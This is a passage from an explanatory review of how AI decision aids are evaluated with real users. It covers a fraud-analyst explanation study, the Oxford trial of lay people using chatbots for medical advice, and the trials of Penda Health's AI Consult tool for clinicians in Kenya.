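- An honest order that goes through is worth 4. The sale itself counts as 1, and the customer's expected future purchases count as 3.
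- An honest order that an analyst blocks costs 0.8. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale, since the customer may simply pay another way, and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases. This gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
- A fraudulent order that goes through costs 3. The retailer refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and it may also attract more fraud and face penalties from card processors.
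- A fraudulent order that an analyst blocks neither earns nor costs anything.

The formula is then:

Percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of honest orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)

If an analyst reviews ten orders of $100, two of them fraudulent, the eight honest orders could bring in 4 × $800 = $3,200. An analyst who makes one mistake has an accuracy of 90%, whichever mistake it is. But missing a fraud costs the retailer $300, a regret of 9.4%, while blocking an honest order costs it $80, a regret of 2.5%.

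The weights also imply that analysts should block an order whenever the chance of fraud is above about 21%, the point at which the expected loss from approving (3 times the chance of fraud) equals the expected loss from blocking (0.8 times the chance that the order is honest). An analyst who wanted to maximise accuracy would block only when fraud was more likely than not. So analysts who do what the retailer wants will make more mistakes than analysts who aim for accuracy, and will score worse in an evaluation based on accuracy.

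At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every order would give an accuracy of 85%, better than the analysts achieved in any condition of the follow-up. If all orders had the same value, its regret would be about 13%, worse than the analysts' in any condition. A retailer that went by accuracy alone would therefore stop reviewing orders, even though keeping its analysts would be better financially.

Regret is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out the time spent on escalated orders. The researchers assumed that a senior analyst takes ten minutes and always reaches the right decision, so an analyst who escalated every order would have zero regret. The researchers therefore report regret alongside average decision time, which includes the ten minutes for each escalated order.

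### What the analysts did

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per order | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 | 2.2% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 | 2.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 | 2.8% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 | 3.2% |
| With random explanations | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 | 1.2% |
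| With irrelevant explanations | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 | 1.6% |

The score now raised accuracy by almost 6 points, whereas in the original study it had seemed to lower accuracy by 11. With the score, analysts blocked 12% of legitimate orders instead of 19%. But regret barely changed, because they still caught only about half of the fraud, and missed fraud costs the retailer most.

Analysts also became much faster with the score, mostly because they escalated less. Without the ten-minute escalation penalties, the average time falls from about 44 seconds to 38, so only 6 of the 28 seconds saved came from analysts' own quicker decisions. The rest was senior analysts' time, which is still a saving for the retailer.

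Compared with the score alone, explanations made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or the rate of escalation. Analysts did take significantly longer with TreeInterpreter (about 14 seconds) and TreeSHAP (about 16 seconds). Most of this was the analysts' own time. Without the penalties, they spent 10 to 15 seconds longer on an order with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or either placebo than with the score alone, and about 4 seconds longer with LIME. Most of the slowdown may come from reading six more lines.

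Meanwhile, the analysts became more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score, and adding explanations raised that figure by more than 10 percentage points. They also rated their information more highly. A company relying on a survey of its analysts would have concluded that the explanations helped.

The analysts could tell sensible explanations from the placebos, which were random or irrelevant, but their ratings didn't show whether the sensible ones improved decisions. With a placebo, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the quality of their information lower than when they had no explanation, even though they could still see the order data and the score.

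Lay people may not make even that distinction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 online participants learn when fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. After each practice case, a third of the participants got a useful explanation, a third got one that contained no new information, and a third got none. On a later test without help, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given uninformative ones, but the two groups rated their explanations equally satisfying.

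### Why the explanations added so little

An explanation of this kind is calculated from the model and the order data, so it adds no new facts about the order. The analysts already had that data and the score. The explanation could still have helped by directing their attention to the right six facts out of 112, but the analysts were experienced and presumably knew where to look.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this account by reanalyzing two older experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive text, but hardly helped when it was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, they offered little useful information beyond what people could already work out. Martin, Chen and colleagues trained statistical models to do the fraud analysts' job from the same information (*A Case Study on Designing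 Evaluations of ML Explanations*, 2023). Those models didn't do significantly better with explanations either, which suggests that the problem was not just that the analysts failed to use the explanations.

In the interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions. They also wanted the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details were easier to find. Both changes would save them some searching, whereas the list of six facts gave them more to read. Amarasinghe and colleagues take this as a reason to design explanations for particular jobs instead of relying on general-purpose methods.

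*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no benefit from making language models' prose explanations persuasive. Among participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 30% made more accurate decisions than the AI did. The share was similar among those given neutral explanations and lower among those given persuasive ones. Persuasive explanations presumably make people more likely to accept the AI's prediction even when it is wrong.

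These results haven't changed how most researchers test explanations. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers still often optimise measures such as faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model, without checking whether those measures relate to usefulness in any real application.

### How far to trust the follow-up

The follow-up is the better study, but its results differ less from the first study's than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Neither study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The effect of the score on accuracy did reverse, and only the follow-up found that explanations slowed analysts down. The researchers attribute the different conclusions to the more realistic design, which seems likely, but they changed the fraud rate, the analysts' options and the sample size together, so nobody can say which change mattered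 most.

The finding of "no significant difference" in regret also doesn't rule out a useful effect. With 500 orders per condition and a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and a few expensive ones could change the result. Martin and colleagues put the 90% margin of error for regret with the score alone at roughly 7% to 11%. An explanation that cut regret from 9% to 8% would very probably not have produced a significant difference, even though it would have saved the retailer about a ninth of its losses.

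Each condition also used a different set of orders, and some sets were harder than others. Martin and colleagues calculated the regret of the fraud model working alone, which no explanation could affect. It was 10.2% on the orders that analysts saw with TreeInterpreter and 16.4% on those they saw with LIME. This difference probably accounts for some of the analysts' poor result with LIME and is a reason not to rank the three methods on these figures.

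The researchers set the cost weights after the experiment, based on an analysis of the data and conversations with the analysts. Choosing a measure afterwards is risky because people can unintentionally favour one that suits their conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other weights and report that their findings held. This is easy to believe for the explanations, because analysts caught around 40% of the fraud with them and 49% with the score alone. A heavier weight on missed fraud would therefore only make the explanations look worse. A lighter weight would bring the measure closer to accuracy, and the explanations made no difference to accuracy.

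The finding that the score didn't improve regret depends much more on the weights. If every blocked customer gave up the sale and half of them never came back, a blocked honest order would cost 2.5 times its value instead of 0.8 times. For orders of equal value, the analysts' error rates would then give a regret of roughly 18% with the data alone and 14% with the score. A retailer with less patient customers could reasonably value the score for its effect on revenue as well as for the time it saved.

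Both studies always presented the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so some of the extra speed and confidence at the second stage may have come from practice rather than the score. Practice doesn't easily explain the slowdown at the third stage, since it should have made the analysts faster. Nor does it easily explain why confidence rose with real explanations and fell again with the placebos, which came last. It does complicate the comparison between real explanations and placebos. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists by the time they saw the placebos.

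The experiment also gave the analysts no feedback. They named this as an important difference from their normal work, where they learn how they are doing and improve. With feedback, analysts might find explanations more useful once they had seen when the explanations were right, or they might learn to skip them. The experiment can't show which would happen because it covered only a few hundred orders and didn't give analysts the results.

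Finally, the study had only three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so they assigned different orders to each condition instead, and they checked that the effects on speed remained after allowing for differences between the analysts. Three people are enough for the retailer's own decision, because they were all the analysts it had available for this work, but they are a weak basis for predicting results elsewhere. A company with many new recruits might get more out of the same explanations, since they don't yet know which of the 112 facts to check first.

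## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache usually has no medical training and nobody to pass the case to, whereas the fraud analysts were professionals who made the same kind of decision all day and could pass a hard case to a senior colleague. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

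*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested whether chatbots help with that decision. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, but the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from that year.

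### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about people who fall ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each vignette until they all agreed on which of five levels of care the patient needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers merged the four lists and accepted any condition on them as correct.

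The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and randomised them into four groups, each meant to resemble the national population. Three groups used a chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two vignettes, choosing a service and naming all the conditions they thought relevant for each. Each group produced 600 responses. Like other vignette trials with intended users, this one is application-grounded for only part of the task.

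This is a demanding test because it compares chatbot users with a control group using the methods people already use. Users of every model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

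The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The University of Oxford (2026) announced these results with a warning that the models "pose risks to real users". Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding where to seek care. The trial supports a slightly weaker conclusion. People who used a chatbot chose the right service about as often as people who used a search engine, and both groups usually chose wrongly. This evidence suggests that patients who switched from a chatbot to a search engine would understand their problem better but be no more likely to choose the right service.

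An evaluation based on self-report would have been more favourable. After the task, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes.

### How the right answers got lost

The models did much better without users. Given the full vignettes and the same two questions, they nearly always named a relevant condition.

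| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

With GPT-4o, the success rate fell by 29 percentage points between the model's own answers and its conversations with users, and by at least another 31 points between those conversations and the users' final answers.

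To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones vignette never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details point towards gallstones. Doctors ask for such details because patients often don't know what matters. Some users also narrowed the conversation by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

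Missing symptoms may not explain all 29 points. The researchers asked the model directly for relevant conditions, whereas a user who typed "what should I do?" might have received sensible advice without a diagnosis.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the transcripts, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model responded mainly to a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model told a British participant to call part of an American phone number and also recommended the Australian emergency line.

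Two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage vignette told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but StatsChat (2026) points out that only the first participant had emphasised that the headache began suddenly, a warning sign of a bleed. The model therefore had some reason to answer differently, but a doctor who heard the other symptoms would have asked about the onset before recommending rest.

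The remaining loss happened after the model had made a correct suggestion. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the study team adds that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they wrote their answers. A doctor can examine the patient and rule out some of the possibilities, but most lay people can't. Two participants relied on the model's manner instead, and one of them explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

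The models' limits matter more for the choice of service. Llama 3 alone was right in 48.8% of cases, so even users who always followed its advice would have gained only a few percentage points over the control group. GPT-4o's users could have gained about 20 points but gained almost none.

### Exam questions as a proxy

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They started with MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and selected the 236 that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten vignettes. They then compared each model's score on the questions for each vignette, 30 scores in all, with the accuracy of the people who had used that model on that vignette.

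The models' exam scores were mostly above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. These scores were higher than users' accuracy in naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than users' accuracy in choosing a service in 26 of them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users' accuracy was below 20%.

The gap between the exam scores and the users' results is not very surprising, given how much information an exam question supplies. But the exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they didn't show where users would struggle. If they had, a hospital could still have used them as a proxy, even though they ran 40 points too high. Noise could explain some of the weak correlation, because a few vignettes had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), and noisy scores hide real relationships.

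An exam format can also distort results even when the questions describe the right cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a report that OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health had recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from four vignettes, each in 16 variants. The model had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions.

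In one experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five newer models an asthma emergency 25 times in an exam format, where they chose a lettered answer, and 25 times in a format where they answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. These results suggested that the exam format had made the models look worse than they were. But in a second experiment, which used the original study's vignettes, models did worse when they answered freely. On the four emergencies, six models recommended too little urgency in 17% of exam-format responses and 50% of free responses.

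All those free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed one level below an emergency. Sixty percent of the free-text answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present. The value of that advice depends on whether the patient checks for the sign and acts on it, which neither format can measure because neither involves a real patient.

### Simulated patients as a proxy

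Simulated users seem to solve that problem at little cost. One language model plays the patient and talks to the model under test. Bean and colleagues reran their trial this way, with GPT-4o as the patient. They gave GPT-4o a vignette and the two questions, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times per vignette, for a total of 300 conversations.

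The simulated patients did much better than the real participants. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%. They also behaved far more uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

The simulation also poorly predicted which vignettes people would find hard. For choosing a service, a 10-point higher score among simulated patients on one vignette than on another corresponded to a score only 2 to 3 points higher among real users. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

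The weak relationship between simulated and real scores for the choice of service counts less against the simulation than it appears to. Nearly all the simulated scores were either 0% or 100%, while real people disagreed with one another much more, so the relationship would have looked weak even if the simulation had correctly identified the hard vignettes. The comparison also uses only ten vignettes per model and has wide margins of error. The lack of any relationship for naming conditions is harder to dismiss. A simulated patient probably passes on the vignette's details in an orderly way and reads every line of the reply, whereas the real participants lost information at both steps.

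A better simulator might do better, but using a more capable model does not guarantee one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a user asks an AI agent to carry out requests. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real ones, and more capable models did not reliably imitate people better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for tasks from the same benchmark, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones. Neither study concerns medicine, where patients have more reason to be vague or frightened than customers do.

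### A symptom checker that helped

Software can help lay people decide where to seek care. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a March 2024 trial with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to get help, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. Ada is a symptom checker, an app that asks structured questions and then gives possible causes and a recommended level of care.

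| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases that need a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada helped mainly because people who used it more often decided, correctly, that they could look after themselves. ChatGPT's advice made people less likely to decide this in the same kind of case. The improvements on emergencies look large with both programs, but there were few emergencies and neither improvement was statistically significant. Too much caution is less dangerous to a patient than too little, but it sends people to doctors they don't need and takes appointments from others.

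A second look at the case doesn't explain Ada's benefit, because the ChatGPT group had a second look too and did not improve.

In this trial, the researchers entered the descriptions into both programs themselves and showed participants the output. ChatGPT therefore received the whole description every time, but it still didn't improve people's decisions. Getting users to supply complete information would probably not be enough to make a chatbot useful to them.

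Participants were reluctant to change their answers, even when Ada's advice was correct. Only 37% of those who first chose wrongly and then received correct advice from Ada switched to the correct answer. Among those who first chose correctly and then received wrong advice, 72% kept their answer.

The result applies to Ada, not to symptom checkers in general. The researchers chose Ada because it had been among the most accurate in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews such tests and finds that the average accuracy of symptom checkers ranged from 26% to 88% across studies, while that of language models ranged from 58% to 70%. The trial also left out the step of answering Ada's questions, where users could omit information, as users of the Oxford chatbots did.

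### Role-play and older models

The Oxford participants were paid £2.25 each to seek advice about symptoms they did not have. People in real pain have more reason to read the advice closely and can describe what they feel without checking a vignette, so the trial may exaggerate how badly people use chatbots. But it may also understate the problem, because the vignette gave participants a clear account of the symptoms to copy. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that real patients often begin with a vague worry, or one they play down, and that tests on ready-made cases skip the work of turning it into a usable description. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

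All four groups were role-playing, however, so low stakes can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions. Low stakes could explain the gap only if using a chatbot well takes more effort than using a search engine, so that carelessness hurts chatbot users more. This is possible, since an NHS page lists a condition's symptoms whether or not the reader thinks to ask about them.

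The control group's lead in naming conditions may also matter less than it seems. People who had just read web pages about particular conditions would have had the names fresh in mind, and a patient can go to the right place without knowing the name of the illness. The choice of service is closer to what patients need, and the groups did equally well on it.

A more serious objection is that the study tested older models. Newer models know more and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, though they doubt that better benchmark scores will necessarily lead to better results with users. No published trial appears to have repeated their comparison using 2026 models, with lay users and a control group without AI.

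Some recent trials compare one AI system with another. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) assigned people to three versions of an agent that helps them prepare for an appointment. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a symptom-assessment agent built on Google's Gemini, with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions to get more information, and they were on average about 28% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the agent's top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a clinician.

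This is good evidence that a developer can recover much of what users leave out by having the model conduct the interview. It also answers part of the role-play objection, because these people were describing their own symptoms. But Breda and colleagues assessed the agent's list of diagnoses, not the users' decisions. In the Oxford trial, chatbots often showed users a correct diagnosis that the users then left out of their final answer.

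Newer models can still give dangerous advice when information is missing. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) used generated conversations between doctors and patients, covering 33 kinds of headache and facial pain. Complete transcripts covered 40 clinical features, and the least complete covered eight. With complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. With the least complete, both it and the smaller GPT-5-mini missed conditions such as meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage at least half the time.

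The models made little allowance for missing information. GPT-5.2 listed about five possible diagnoses however much information it was given. Auger and Scott also asked it whether the patient needed a particular test, and let it answer that it was inappropriate to decide. It gave that answer only 13.8% of the time with the least complete transcripts and 5.2% of the time with complete ones. Both models advised against a lumbar puncture, which samples the fluid around the spinal cord, in every subarachnoid haemorrhage case that called for one. GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or routine follow-up in up to 54.8% of emergencies that threatened the patient's life or sight.

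These patients were simulated, and the models received finished transcripts and couldn't ask questions, so the study can't predict how often real users would be harmed. But it shows that a model can have nearly all the necessary medical knowledge and still fail to treat a missing fact as a reason for caution.

Records of real use give no clear sign that newer models have solved the problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In all four countries, the share of health conversations rated as high-risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise may mean that the advice got worse, or that people brought more serious problems to the newer models as they came to trust them. Only a randomised trial could separate the two explanations.

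## A language model checking clinicians' notes in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool used at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, automatically sends the notes that clinicians already write to a language model. Clinicians therefore don't have to decide what to tell the model or what to ask it, as chatbot users in the Oxford trial did. Two studies have tested the tool in ordinary care. The first relied mainly on physicians' reviews of the records, and the second mainly on patient outcomes.

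### What AI Consult does

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and often has no senior colleague to consult.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what happens during a visit. The officer types into an electronic record with separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the officer moves on from a field, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of problems that deserve each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and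 red as a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can change the plan or keep it, even after a red alert.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a patient's blood test showed anaemia, but the officer had diagnosed only tonsillitis. The tool flagged the omission, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

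Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The model sees only the notes, so it can't correct for a symptom that the officer never recorded, except by asking for more detail.

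### The quality-improvement study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579, probably because two digits were swapped. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

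In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell by about 7 percentage points from roughly 57%, and the share with a diagnostic error fell by 5 to 6 points from roughly 35%.

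The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, far below the 0.87 that Vishwarupe and colleagues' coders reached. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it probably didn't create this one. A bias towards fuller notes is more worrying. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit and the others about 490. Someone who reads only the record can't easily tell better care from better notes. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where writing more down would help most.

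The improvement also depended on coaching. During the first month, clinicians left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where Penda logged the alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and by 13% afterwards. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see much less benefit.

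Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey. All 36 said the tool had improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Clinicians who liked the tool may have been more willing to reply.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and data were missing for about 60% of patients.

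OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. This is a reason for other people to run a second evaluation, with a measure that depends less on what clinicians write.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an application-grounded evaluation. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no part in the trial's design or analysis, but it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

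| | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Visits or patients | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Efforts to encourage use | Coaching, rankings and recognition | No added incentives or enforcement |
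| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

Treatment failure meant a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. The researchers had chosen this kind of outcome early. *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary that the trial's sponsor, PATH, published before the trial began, already gives return visits and emergency care as the main concern.

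Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

### Why the trial randomised clinicians

A trial that switched the tool on or off at random for each patient would have understated its effect, because officers learn from the alerts and would apply what they had learned even when the tool was off. In the first study, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and barely changed among those who could not.

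Agweyu and colleagues therefore assigned each officer to one condition for the whole trial. This is called cluster randomisation, because it assigns a group of people together, here all the patients of one officer. Its disadvantage is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. The usual correction is the design effect:

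Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results of one officer's patients are. The researchers planned for 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. Even that slight similarity means the trial needs 1.5 times as many patients as it would if their results were independent.

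Cluster randomisation doesn't entirely stop learning from spreading between groups. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. The trial also began enrolling patients four days after the first study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably already used the tool for weeks. If they kept the habits they had learned, that would have made the two groups look more alike.

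### How the adjusted figure can favour the tool

The raw rates give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool, and the adjusted ratio of 0.77 points the other way. This can happen when the two groups have different shares of patients at high-risk clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics, in which the tool reduces failures by a fifth at both:

| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
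|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 72 (2.4%) | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of the patients whose clinicians had it were at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids the problem by comparing patients within clinics.

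In the real trial, the split between patients with and without the tool also varied by clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, Kawangware had 329 and 24, and Pipeline had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates by clinic, so differences between clinics are a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the reversal. Differences between individual officers, which the analysis also adjusts for, could have contributed.

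The adjusted figure is better to use, but it depends on a statistical model and is less reliable than a difference visible in the raw counts. The separate estimates for each clinic favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all the clinics. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the ratio as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description does not show that slightly more patients had failed treatment with the tool than without it.

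### Notes, prescriptions and alerts

As in the first study, officers with the tool kept better records in the trial. In the 2,000 visits the expert panel reviewed, they had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Their notes were also more complete.

The tool did not measurably change prescribing. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Six of the 30 patients who received malaria drugs with the tool had tested negative or not been tested, compared with seven of 29 without it. These groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs, while running the model cost about 4 cents per patient.

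The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Officers refused advice outright only 232 times, so refusals can't account for all 716 unjustified decisions. Even if the panel objected to every refusal and every case of full compliance, 289 of its objections would still concern advice that officers followed in part. This could have happened if officers fixed one problem in an alert and left another. Like the chatbot users, officers did not act on much of the good advice they were shown. But the panel could judge only from the record, and some officers may have had reasons they didn't write down.

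Following more of the advice would not always be better. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), several of the same researchers had reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's earlier version and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. The newer version's red alerts look safer, but a sample of red alerts can't show how often the model gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

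### How many patients a rare outcome needs

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Ignoring clustering, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

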